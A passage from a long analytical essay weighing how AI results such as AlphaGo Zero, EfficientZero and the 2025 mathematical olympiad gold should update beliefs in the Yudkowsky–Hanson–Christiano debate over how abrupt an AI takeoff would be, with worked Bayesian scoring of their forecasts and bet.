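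The verdicts on sharing mostly concern who would benefit from a takeoff. Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought an economy with machine intelligence would grow very quickly. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to keep most of its gains, partly because even two AIs of the same design would form thoughts "written in a different language" (p. 278). Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in most technologies, and gains to spread (pp. 339–340). By 2023 most leading systems used one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it could help with speech, text and images. That makes it less likely that one project will get far ahead of the rest, but everyone might still go through a very fast takeoff together.

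One commenter thought Yudkowsky had won the argument about whether AI systems would share what they learn, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and language models can learn from each other only by training on each other's outputs. Another pointed to experiments that combined networks by averaging their weights. The first commenter's side replied that this works only if the networks share a starting point and early training, which would rule out most pairs of large language models.

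The verdict on computing power matters more for abruptness. According to the blogger, the computing power used in training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, roughly a 65,000-fold increase, and was nearly always key to better performance. Hanson had written in 2011 that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people "implement old methods more vigorously" (p. 497). If that remains true, an AI has to buy, rent or steal machines to become much smarter, which takes time and may attract attention. Steadily growing hardware budgets are also a reason to expect smooth progress before the threshold, a reason that someone who thought a 1996 desktop had enough computing power would not have had.

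Commenters objected that people in 2008 could have done little with modern chips without modern algorithms, but would have benefited greatly from the paper that introduced the transformer. Another commenter noted that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and that a decent language model now runs on a laptop. A critic replied that laptop models were much less capable than large ones, and that running a trained model is not the same as learning.

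Yudkowsky later attributed AI's need for so much computing power to the researchers' limitations, not to a basic fact about computer science. A smarter AI might therefore still find efficient methods that people had missed. This could be true, but it changes what the claim predicts. In 2008, the claim gave people some reason to expect human researchers to make large gains from better algorithms. In the later version, those gains may not come until an AI does the research, so the record of human researchers can no longer be strong evidence against the claim.

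On the number of insights, the blogger leaned towards Hanson because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter thought the small tricks were mostly a sign of haste. He bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 using very simple code and at most two concrete insights beyond GPT-3. The blogger and the commenter could agree on every detail of both systems and still disagree about whom the evidence favors, because Yudkowsky never said how big an improvement has to be to count as an insight.

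Human knowledge was just as hard to score. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but DeepMind's later StarCraft program started from human games, and GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written. The blogger called the question too unclear to settle, while one commenter would have scored it in Hanson's favor. On simple designs, Yudkowsky later recalled arguing in the debate that people can design cars without a part of the brain for car design. The blogger searched the volume for this argument and found only a related claim, that an AI that could do a human researcher's job could also learn many other jobs.

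The blogger thought Hanson had done slightly better overall, though someone who gave enough weight to Cyc could call it a draw. Another reader concluded from the disagreement that if the time for a prediction has passed and people still can't agree on whether it came true, it may not have been much of a prediction.

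## Two jumps that were counted as support: AlphaGo Zero and EfficientZero

Readers of the 2008 debate still disagree about what Yudkowsky's theory implied for the years before the threshold. But we know how he publicly responded to two later results that looked like jumps. In October 2017 he cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson, and in November 2021 he cited the Atari program EfficientZero as evidence against Christiano. Hanson and Christiano both replied.

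### A Go program that learned without human games

The first versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, learned partly from records of expert games. They used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. According to Yudkowsky, it ran on four of Google's specialized chips, became superhuman after three days of self-play and was the strongest version yet.

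The AlphaGo series was a jump by almost any standard. In 2014 Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Christiano later put the best program in the AlphaGo series about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress at the earlier rate in about five. Allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, his best guess was that DeepMind was ten years ahead of the trend. He found this less surprising than Yudkowsky did, because few people had worked seriously on Go programs before DeepMind.

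Yudkowsky began his case against Hanson by pointing to the human knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero did not use. Hanson had put great weight on accumulated knowledge, and Yudkowsky understood this as Hanson's main reason for not expecting rapid gains in many fields at once. Go players had built up openings and tactics over centuries and taught them to children from an early age, but the program got better when DeepMind discarded all of this knowledge.

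He made a similar point about design. Hanson doubted that an AI's architecture mattered much compared with its knowledge and special-purpose parts, but DeepMind had simplified the architecture, removed every handcrafted feature, and again got better results.

Yudkowsky also thought Hanson's view implied that no single lab could get far ahead, because each would need components from many other firms. AlphaGo Zero needed few such components. He wrote that if nobody else could build it, the reason was either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill in using ideas that others had published.

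None of these arguments depends on how fast progress was. If Go programs had improved steadily for thirty years and ended up as a simple network that taught itself, Yudkowsky could still have said that human knowledge turned out to be unnecessary and that design mattered. So smooth progress after 2017 doesn't weaken these arguments, and we can't tell from them how he would have interpreted it.

### Speed as evidence

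Yudkowsky's remaining argument was about speed. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so much stronger than people that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. He said this showed that AI can make gains that look like foom without any self-improvement. He prefaced the point with "though it wasn't necessary to my argument", since most of his case for foom rested on self-improvement.

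At the end of the post, Yudkowsky again wrote that although AlphaGo obviously lacked whatever makes humans so general and did not improve itself, people could still learn something about the speed of gains from systems like it. He added that the debate could start to settle in favor of fast gains before AI reached the stages he had emphasized. Yudkowsky himself therefore connected progress before the threshold with takeoff, and if fast gains in a narrow program are evidence about takeoff, slow gains must be too.

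He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains. An event he didn't expect can still support his view if the other side expected it even less. If such a jump had a 10 percent chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 2 percent chance on Hanson's, the jump was strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and a period without one would have been almost no evidence against it.

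But this works only the first time. Yudkowsky concluded that reality was more extreme than his own position, so after 2017 he should have considered further jumps more likely. If his estimate of the chance of a jump in the next period rose to 40 percent and that of Hanson's side rose to 10, a period without a jump would lower someone's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50 percent to 40. The more he learned from AlphaGo about how quickly AI can advance, the more later years without a jump should have counted against his view.

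Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed game a program can practice alone. He answered that humans had played the same closed game for centuries, and a program had passed them in three days. If Hanson's side now said that the real world contains facts that even a very fast mind can learn only slowly, Yudkowsky wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. The request was reasonable, and his own side could have done the same. Believers in abrupt takeoff who thought early progress was unrelated to what happens at the threshold could have written that down in 2017, when early progress looked good for their view.

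### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across nearly all economic tasks. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or close to the last.

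He granted that architecture can matter a lot within a simple tool. But he argued that most real problems require programmers to combine many tools in complicated ways, and that the main difficulty is then managing that complexity. So he thought the best evidence would be how complex the most broadly capable systems turn out to be, and that one more simple tool would be weak evidence either way.

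When a reader complained that Hanson was treating the program as no evidence at all, Hanson compared it to a large terrorist attack. Such an attack is, strictly speaking, evidence that attacks have become more frequent or deadlier. But every day without one is slight evidence of the opposite, and the evidence from the attack and from all the quiet days before it may cancel out.

Here Hanson, who expected few jumps in AI, applied the theorem of conservation of expected evidence to one of them. He was right that nobody should look at the day of the attack alone. But the evidence from attacks and quiet days cancels out only if attacks come about as often as people expected. Three attacks in a year when one was likely would show that something has changed. To say that AlphaGo Zero was no net evidence either way, Hanson needed a count of jumps and quiet periods in AI. He had asked for something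 similar after AlphaGo's earlier victories, which Yudkowsky had also claimed as support. Hanson wanted a formal dataset of software innovations that could show whether some kinds of AI advanced in unusually large and general steps, and he said he did not see such a pattern yet.

His reply deals better with speed than with the discarded knowledge. The same reader pointed out that older Go and chess programs contained many details specific to the game, and that DeepMind had improved performance by removing such details. That is evidence about complexity, Hanson's own criterion, though it comes from a narrow system. More evidence came within two months, when DeepMind reported that a version of the program had taught itself chess in a day and beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A reader of the forum copy of Yudkowsky's post had expected programs like AlphaGo to play chess reasonably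 well, but had doubted that they could match Stockfish on equal hardware. He calculated that DeepMind had used perhaps 5,000 times as much computing power as its opponent, and that Stockfish might have improved about as much with the extra hardware.

After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI forecasting, reread the post and thought much of it applied again. A standard network with enough computing power was beating specialized programs at many language tasks, without extra training for each. Hanson had asked for evidence from broad systems, and GPT-3 was far broader than a Go program. Its design was also simple, which counts against Hanson. But GPT-3 is much weaker evidence for an abrupt takeoff. Kokotajlo noted that it improved on its predecessor just by being bigger, and that the improvement curves showed no sign of flattening. Such gains come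 from larger budgets, and outsiders can anticipate them.

### What readers said would change their minds

One reader asked Hanson's supporters what evidence would convince them that AI would foom, and another asked people who expected a foom what evidence would convince them that it wouldn't.

Only one person said what would count as evidence against foom. He gave a small foom some chance, and said he would update against foom if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own connections and design but saw no large improvement. Self-modification is the mechanism that is supposed to make takeoff abrupt, so he could consistently ignore both a sudden success at Go and five years without a jump, as long as nobody had seriously tried it.

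The reader who leaned towards Hanson, and who wanted to see AI grow more capable without growing more complex, thought AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a trend but that one case was weak evidence. Someone else counted it as the third or fourth case, after similar successes in image recognition and Atari games. A reader who was unsure about the speed of takeoff wanted to know, among other things, whether slow human thinking takes up most of the time in important research. If it does, a faster mind could speed research up enormously.

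None of these readers said a sudden jump in some ability would persuade them. They were a handful of people in a comment thread, but they show that a person could care about takeoff, follow the Go results closely and still put little weight on speed, unlike Yudkowsky, who used it as evidence.

### An Atari program and a claim of falsification

Four years later, Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about a different program, EfficientZero. It learned to play Atari video games with very little practice, when most such programs needed millions or even billions of steps. Learning from little practice is called sample efficiency, and the usual test of it allows about two hours of play on each of 26 games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* reports that EfficientZero's average score was 194.3 percent of a human tester's and its median was 109.0 percent. The average is much higher than the median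 because the program did extremely well at a few games.

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that predicts the consequences of its moves and searches through them before choosing. MuZero learned to predict mainly from the points it scored, which in some games are rare. The most helpful change was training the program to predict the next state of the game as well, so that it learned something at every step.

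On November 3, 2021, in an online discussion with Christiano and others, Yudkowsky wrote that this result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI. He chose this example because he considered MuZero's line of research the closest to general intelligence, and because DeepMind had put a lot of effort into it. If Christiano was right, small teams should not be able to leap past a well-funded leader in an important field.

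Yudkowsky first warned that he didn't know how large the leap was. MuZero had trained on 200 million frames of video, and he thought EfficientZero had used 100,000, which would make it up to 2,000 times as efficient. But MuZero had reached a higher score. Another participant noted that EfficientZero scored about 2.8 times as high as the previous best program after the same amount of play. Yudkowsky thought this figure was meaningless, because a ratio of scores doesn't show how far ahead a program is. He wanted to know how much play the older program would have needed to reach the same score.

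He put this question to gwern (2021), in *EfficientZero*, a pseudonymous writer on AI. The fair comparison was with a version of MuZero that reuses its past experience. After 200,000 frames, this version reached about 50 percent of the human score, and EfficientZero reached about 190 percent. If the older program kept improving at the same rate, it would need 190/50, or 3.8 times as many frames, to catch up. That is about 760,000 frames. (People in the discussion counted frames in different ways, but this doesn't affect the ratio.)

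The estimate assumes that a program learns at a constant rate. Learning usually slows with practice, so the true ratio may be higher, as Christiano suspected. Yudkowsky wrote to EfficientZero's first author, who replied that the team had not measured the ratio because the runs would take too much time and computing power. The best available figure was therefore fourfold or somewhat more, so what might have been a 2,000-fold leap now looked like an ordinary improvement.

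### Christiano's answer

Christiano answered that a fourfold gain was close to the usual pace and didn't amaze him. He guessed that the best method had become about four times as efficient in one year, and that MuZero had then about doubled that efficiency the next year. If his guesses are right, sample efficiency had grown eightfold in two years, and at that rate a fourfold gain takes sixteen months. That would put EfficientZero only about four months ahead of its trend, compared with about ten years for the Go programs. Even a hundredfold gain would have been less than four and a half years of progress at that rate.

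Christiano also looked at how hard people had been trying. DeepMind had not designed MuZero to learn from two hours of play, and a small academic group held the previous record on this test. Its program was better at predicting what would happen next but did not search through possible moves as MuZero did. Christiano thought an academic who knew the area would have predicted a clear gain from combining the two methods, but doing so was difficult because MuZero's search was hard to reproduce. He expected steady progress where many people compete over something valuable, and learning Atari games in two hours had almost no economic value.

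Yudkowsky thought that if the jump was large, Christiano had to "defy or excuse" it, by denying that it had happened or explaining why it didn't count, and could not treat it as perfectly normal. If the jump happened because the area had been neglected, the last step to AGI might happen for the same reason. Yudkowsky said his view allowed the decisive research to be in an area that few people had worked on since a prototype two years earlier.

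Christiano rejected the choice between defying and excusing. He thought a fourfold jump in a year becomes less likely as more people work on a problem, but never impossible. He agreed that his view depended on AGI coming from a crowded field, and he expected anything close to AGI to receive more than a thousand times the attention that this Atari test did. EfficientZero would have surprised him if DeepMind had already tried about as hard and failed, because he would then have given a second project of that size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of making big progress. A large application of AI that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would challenge his view more seriously, for example if this Atari paper turned out to be crucial for robots.

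This answer makes Christiano's view somewhat harder to refute, since after a surprise he can call many fields neglected. But he had also committed himself to a pattern that later events could contradict.

### A demand for equal treatment

On October 19, two weeks before he brought up EfficientZero, Yudkowsky posted a link to a graph of record results in AI and called it "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view over his own. In discussing EfficientZero, he asked whether the graph still counted, since most of its records were not for profitable tasks either. If Christiano could discount EfficientZero because little money depended on the benchmark, then people shouldn't update much in Christiano's favor on most of that graph.

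This applies the symmetry test to Christiano. If his theory makes no predictions about unprofitable benchmarks, their smooth improvement can't count as evidence for it. He replied that most things people work on a lot improve gradually. This version of his view depends on effort, and researchers can put years into a benchmark that earns nobody any money. Each curve on the graph should then count in proportion to the work behind it, so EfficientZero should count for rather little, because rather little work had gone into sample-efficient Atari. That is consistent, but someone has to find out how much work went into each curve before counting a smooth one as support for Christiano.

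Even when a lot of research has gone into a benchmark, a smooth curve may be weaker evidence than it looks. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* considers the best scores on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which had risen fairly smoothly for seven years even though only about ten kinds of improvement seemed to explain most of the rise. The post attributes part of the smoothness to growing computing power and part to researchers' efforts to set records. Teams have a reason to keep adding small adjustments until they beat the record, and then to publish at once, even if they beat it only slightly. If researchers would produce a smooth curve even from a few large ideas, then smoothness is nearly as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, and an update of an iota may have been right.

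Yudkowsky's remark about the graph also matters because he made it before he had a jump to defend, and it counted against his own view. In October 2021, at least, he treated smooth progress as evidence for the other side.

### The cost of a wider forecast

Christiano's best reply was about how to score forecasts. He said that if Yudkowsky's expectations were slightly more spread out than his own, EfficientZero was definitely evidence for Yudkowsky. But a forecaster who gives surprising results a higher probability has to give unsurprising ones a lower probability, and most results are unsurprising. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky was citing isolated events that had perhaps a 10 percent chance on Christiano's view, without explaining how he could give them a higher probability and not score worse on the other 90 percent.

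Suppose Christiano gives each new result a 10 percent chance of being a jump, and Yudkowsky gives it 20 percent. A jump doubles the odds that Yudkowsky's forecasts are better. Any other result multiplies them by 80/90, or about 0.89, which seems like a negligible change. After ten results, someone who started at 50 percent on each forecaster should believe the following.

| Jumps among ten results | Probability that Yudkowsky's forecasts are better |
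|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 78% |

If one result in ten is a jump, the results overall favor Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's, even though the jump is probably the only result anyone will discuss. With these numbers, jumps must make up more than about one result in seven to favor Yudkowsky. Nobody in the discussion had a list of results to count, so the exchange could not settle whose view the results favored. Christiano repeatedly asked for predictions in advance, which later led to a bet on the mathematical olympiad. Yudkowsky answered that he found it hard to name an event on which his view made a strong prediction, because he thought the future was mostly unpredictable.

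### "You win a Bayes point"

On November 5 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, said he was confused because he had expected Yudkowsky to drop the word "falsifying" once the estimate came down to fourfold. He wondered whether Yudkowsky had meant all along that a fourfold gain would refute Christiano. Yudkowsky replied that the confusion was probably his own fault, and that he had at first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold. He said a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano at all, but a tenfold gain could drive the kind of jumpy progress he had in mind.

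Meanwhile, DeepMind had published a similar method, tested on different games. By gwern's reading of a graph, it was about five times as sample-efficient as ordinary MuZero. A small team had therefore not pulled far ahead of DeepMind. One participant also heard from a friend at DeepMind that researchers there had tried the idea before they were interested in sample efficiency, found that it didn't help and dropped it.

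Christiano then listed three things that had turned out as he would have guessed. The gain was smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, DeepMind had comparable results, and DeepMind had not cared much about this benchmark. He agreed that he would have had to move towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of the three had happened. But that update would make sense only if Yudkowsky had given that outcome a higher probability than Christiano had, and therefore a lower probability to what actually happened. Christiano said it was only fair that he get some credit every time something looked boring.

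Christiano had derived the rule behind the symmetry test for this case, and Yudkowsky accepted it, writing "I broadly agree; you win a Bayes point." Yudkowsky's view had allowed for a big jump here, while Christiano's had implied there shouldn't be one, and it mostly hadn't happened. Yudkowsky put part of his mistake down to the "winner's curse" of exciting news: the results people notice first tend to be the ones whose importance they have overestimated. Someone who updates on each announced breakthrough and never checks it later will therefore drift towards believing in abrupt takeoff, because nobody announces dull results with the opposite exaggeration.

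Yudkowsky also said that if progress is jerky even before the end, Christiano should win a little in most weeks, and Yudkowsky should win back more once every year or two. This is close to a forecast, so we can ask how much it should count against jerky progress if the big wins never came. Suppose large surprises arrive at random, on average once every two years if progress is jerky and once every ten years if it is smooth. Five years without one would have an 8 percent chance if progress is jerky and 61 percent if it is smooth. Someone who began with a 50 percent probability of jerky progress would then lower it to about 12 percent.

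Her belief in abrupt takeoff should fall less, because takeoff could be abrupt even after smooth progress. If she thinks progress has a 60 percent chance of being jerky when an abrupt takeoff is coming and a 30 percent chance otherwise, the same five years would lower her belief in abrupt takeoff from 50 percent to about 39 percent. These numbers are invented, except for the rate of once every two years, which comes from the slow end of Yudkowsky's range.

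### How far the two cases reach

Yudkowsky is only one person, though the leading proponent of abrupt takeoff, and speed was only part of what he cited. Most of his 2017 post was about knowledge, design and one laboratory's lead, and he was arguing against Hanson, who had not made Christiano's predictions about smooth trends. In 2021 he attached a condition to his claim and gave the claim up within two days. It would be unfair to quote either episode as if he had said his theory depended on a game.

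In 2021 he gave up his belief about the size of the gain. He never said that an Atari benchmark was irrelevant to takeoff, and he still thought a tenfold gain would have mattered. So he treated a large early jump as informative on both occasions, and by the end of November 2021 he had agreed that the absence of such a jump must count somewhat against abrupt takeoff. Anyone who relied on the speed of AlphaGo as evidence, including him, has to withdraw that argument before claiming that abrupt takeoff predicts nothing about early systems.

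In the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave a version of his view on which neither jumps nor smooth curves would be much evidence. He told Karnofsky that a tenfold gain was not really the key. He thought it more likely that some step towards AGI would go from impossible to possible but expensive, perhaps through a technique that looked like only a 20 percent improvement when it was published. He pictured general intelligence starting to work once enough pieces were in place. Benchmarks could then rise smoothly until shortly before an abrupt takeoff. But someone confident of this in early November would have had little reason to care whether EfficientZero's gain was fourfold or a hundredfold, and Yudkowsky cared enough to write to its first author.

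## A bet with the updates stated in advance: gold at the mathematical olympiad

In the same online conversation of late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one event to which they gave clearly different odds, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is the best-known mathematics contest for school students. Contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems worth seven points each. In February 2022, Christiano published the odds and explained how he expected to change his beliefs if an AI won gold.

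### How they arrived at 8 and 16 percent

Yudkowsky brought up the olympiad as something that would not surprise him, saying he could imagine shocking headlines about automated theorem proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano gave a gold in 2024 about a 1 percent chance, and one by the end of 2025 less than 4 percent. Another participant mentioned that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance by 2025 at about 8 percent. Yudkowsky doubled that figure and said his own was at least 16 percent, though he would have to look into it to say how much higher.

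Christiano then went through ten recent contests and found that he had underestimated how often four solved problems out of six are enough for gold. He could imagine a very good theorem prover winning gold in two of the ten, and four others looked tough but possible. He raised his estimate for gold to 8 percent and kept 4 percent for the narrower claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests.

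Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, sets out the terms. An AI built before the contest had to win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, within the students' time limits. The terms defined the "hardest problem" as the sixth, unless the sixth was in geometry, or the third was in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and the sixth in algebra. In those cases it was the third. Christiano put the chance of a bronze or silver medal at perhaps 20 percent and said that neither would change his mind.

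### One bit or an eighth of a bit

Christiano stated the stakes in bits of "epistemic credit", which measure how much more weight a listener should give one forecaster than the other. Suppose the listener trusts the two men equally at the start.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Credit | Yudkowsky's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 67% |
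| No gold | 92% | 84% | 0.13 bits to Christiano | 48% |

This listener gives gold a 12 percent chance, halfway between the two forecasts. Her average later weight on Yudkowsky is therefore:

0.12 × 66.7% + 0.88 × 47.7% = 50%

The two possible changes balance, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Christiano wrote down both amounts of credit in advance, rounding his own to an eighth of a bit.

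Each of them also expected a small gain. By his own odds, Yudkowsky had a 16 percent chance of gaining one bit and an 84 percent chance of losing 0.13, an average gain of 0.05 bits. Christiano's average gain, by his own odds, was 0.04 bits. It would take twenty or more bets like this to produce one expected bit, and Christiano said he would have preferred a bigger portfolio. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could risk something too, but found no clear disagreement that would be resolved soon enough.

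### What gold was supposed to change

Christiano expected gold to change his views on AI timelines and takeoff, as well as on Yudkowsky's skill. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40 percent. It might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff more than slow growth in the size of AI systems does.

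He didn't say what he would conclude about takeoff if no AI won gold, but his numbers imply it. He gave gold an 8 percent chance, so without it his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen to:

(30% − 0.08 × 50%) / 0.92 = 28%

His probability of transformative AI by 2040 should have fallen to about 24 percent. Christiano had thus agreed that an early success in mathematics would be evidence for the other side, which implied that its absence would be slight evidence for his own. Using his likelihoods, someone who began 70 percent confident in abrupt takeoff would rise to 84 percent after a gold and fall to 68 percent without one.

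It is less clear that 20 points was the right size for the increase. In the same post, Christiano said he would learn little from a gold about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Theorem proving was not a crowded field, since few people had worked on it. But continuity in crowded fields was central to his case for a gradual takeoff, so his reason for the 20 points has to be the one about engineering effort. He gave that reason in a single sentence.

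He added that if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would shift his view in the same direction, but somewhat less.

### The result in July 2025

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. He said the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Two days later Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of its Gemini model had matched OpenAI's score, solving five of the six problems for 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Davies (2025) reported that the olympiad had confirmed DeepMind's result, while OpenAI had evaluated its own. *Humans beat AI gold-level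 score at top maths contest* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported that five students got full marks.

In a comment on a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had explained before the contest when he would concede. He would not give partial credit, but he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He also chose between two readings of the deadline. Yudkowsky had once said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which might have allowed a later attempt at the 2025 problems, and Christiano would have given that version a probability of about 10 percent.

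The choice did not matter, because both systems had produced five complete solutions within the time limit and both companies announced them within a week of the contest. The market had stood at 45 percent shortly beforehand. It resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, and Christiano confirmed the outcome, according to a comment under his post.

Christiano did better on the forecast about the hardest problem. Both systems failed to solve the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under his rule because it was in combinatorics. In 2024, the third problem counted as the hardest because it was in combinatorics and the sixth was in algebra. A DeepMind system solved the sixth that year, but no AI solved the third. Yudkowsky never put a number on this forecast. If he had again doubled Christiano's figure, from 4 to 8 percent, Christiano would have gained only about 0.06 bits.

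An AI won gold in one year out of four and didn't solve the hardest problem. Christiano had promised a smaller update in that case, so his probability of a hard takeoff should be between 30 and 50 percent if he kept to his plan and learned nothing else.

### Early progress and abrupt progress

He did learn other things, including how the gold came about. The gold medal came in 2025, earlier than most people had forecast, but progress can be early without being abrupt. In an invented example, Anna gives a 60 percent chance to slow, smooth progress in AI, 20 percent to fast, smooth progress and 20 percent to jumpy progress. She thinks gold by 2025 has a 4 percent chance if progress is slow and smooth, 20 percent if it is fast and smooth, and 12 percent if it is jumpy. News of the gold raises her probability of fast, smooth progress from 20 to 45 percent, but her probability of jumpy progress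 only from 20 to 27 percent.

Then Anna hears that an AI narrowly missed gold a year earlier. If she thinks a near miss is three times as likely when progress is smooth, her probability of jumpy progress falls to 11 percent, lower than before she heard about either contest.

DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, note that those systems needed two to three days of computation and experts to translate the problems into formal language, whereas the 2025 model read the problems as written and finished within the contest's time limit. That is a big improvement in a year, but it is hard to call a jump. Christiano had said in 2022 that theorem proving had practically no trend to extrapolate, so nobody could calculate how many years ahead of trend the medal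 was, as he had for the Go result.

There was some evidence for jumpiness. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the result surprised many of his own colleagues, and that a small team had achieved it with an idea few of them had believed in. This sounds like Yudkowsky's picture of progress. But DeepMind reached the same score at the same contest by a somewhat different method, so the idea didn't put OpenAI ahead of its main rival. Huang and Yang also reached gold level by having existing models check and revise their own proofs, as they report in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Two of their three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, were on the market before the contest. The mathematician Daniel Litt said in a later Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that basically every leading model had by then reached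 gold on the last olympiad.

Gold was good evidence that powerful AI would come sooner than Christiano had thought in 2022. It was much weaker evidence for an abrupt takeoff, and if anything, the way it came about favors a gradual one.

### How much was news by July 2025

The research group Epoch AI doubted that the medal showed much even about AI's mathematical ability. Its *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated that year's easiest problem 5 and the sixth problem 50. The models solved the other five problems, all rated 25 or less. Yet Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The sixth problem was one of only three since 2000 rated 50. The contest therefore had no problems between what AI could already do and what was probably far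 out of reach.

The solutions supported the same conclusion. The third problem mostly required doing the obvious thing, and the models did it. On the first, a person can see that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. Epoch AI thought the real gain was in reliability, since each model submitted one proof per problem and none of the five had a logical gap.

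Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned that the baseline was high and that some results might generate hype without being very informative, so the point was not just a way of playing down the result afterwards.

Yudkowsky can get a full bit for the medal even if Epoch AI was right, because the bit comes from comparing forecasts made in 2021, and some of the evidence for his forecast arrived before the contest. A listener who followed the market and gave gold a 45 percent chance just beforehand should already have had about 56 percent of her weight on Yudkowsky. That is the average of 67 percent (her weight if AI won gold) and 48 percent (her weight if it didn't), weighted by the chance of each. The medal then raised her weight from 56 to 67 percent. If she had moved all the way to 67 after the silver in 2024, she would have been counting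 evidence she didn't yet have.

Epoch AI's account also shows how much the bet depended on luck. The olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one. With a more typical set, the threshold for gold would probably have been lower, but the same models might have solved only four problems and still missed it. Christiano would then have won his eighth of a bit, even though the AI was the same.

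### How much credit Yudkowsky earned

A reader of Christiano's post thought one bit was far too large an update, because neither man had studied the question in much depth. He would have multiplied Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05 after a gold, and Christiano's by about 1.005 without one. If the two start with equal weights, Yudkowsky's becomes 51.2 percent after a gold or 49.9 percent without one, and the average is again almost exactly 50 percent.

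Christiano largely agreed. He thought a one-bit update would be right if the listener were choosing between two fixed sets of forecasts. But she wants to know whose model of AI is better, and the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man. He moved his advice about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

Christiano later gave another reason for caution. Yudkowsky had picked the olympiad because they disagreed about it most, and anyone who searches another person's forecasts for the strangest one is likely to find a mistake. Christiano thought he had overestimated the difficulty of problems in a field he knew well, and had only partly corrected for this. If he had stayed at 4 percent, gold would have earned Yudkowsky two bits, even though the theories of takeoff would have been the same. But Christiano didn't attribute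 his loss mainly to this. Even before the 2025 contest, he said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

A forecast as high as Yudkowsky's didn't require expecting an abrupt takeoff. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16 percent. One reader of his post said 30 percent, because of an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. That reader scored about 1.9 bits better than Christiano, nearly twice Yudkowsky's margin, without relying on any theory of takeoff.

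Christiano did quite well compared with other forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts gave gold by 2025 an 8.6 percent chance. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave it 2.3 percent. If we treat the questions as the same, Christiano gained 1.8 bits on the superforecasters, more than he lost to Yudkowsky. The tournament also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks to humanity. Success in forecasting the olympiad is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecaster is right about takeoff, unless the forecast came from his theory of takeoff. Yudkowsky's did not, since he got it by doubling a number on Metaculus.

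## Whether progress from 2019 to mid-2024 was smooth

Whether AI progress jumped between 2019 and mid-2024 depends on what one measures. The period begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, and ends just before developers began training leading language models to reason at length before answering. Christiano and Yudkowsky could score their bet because they had agreed beforehand what would count as a gold medal, but nobody made a similar agreement about jumps in AI during these years.

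### Years of progress gained at once

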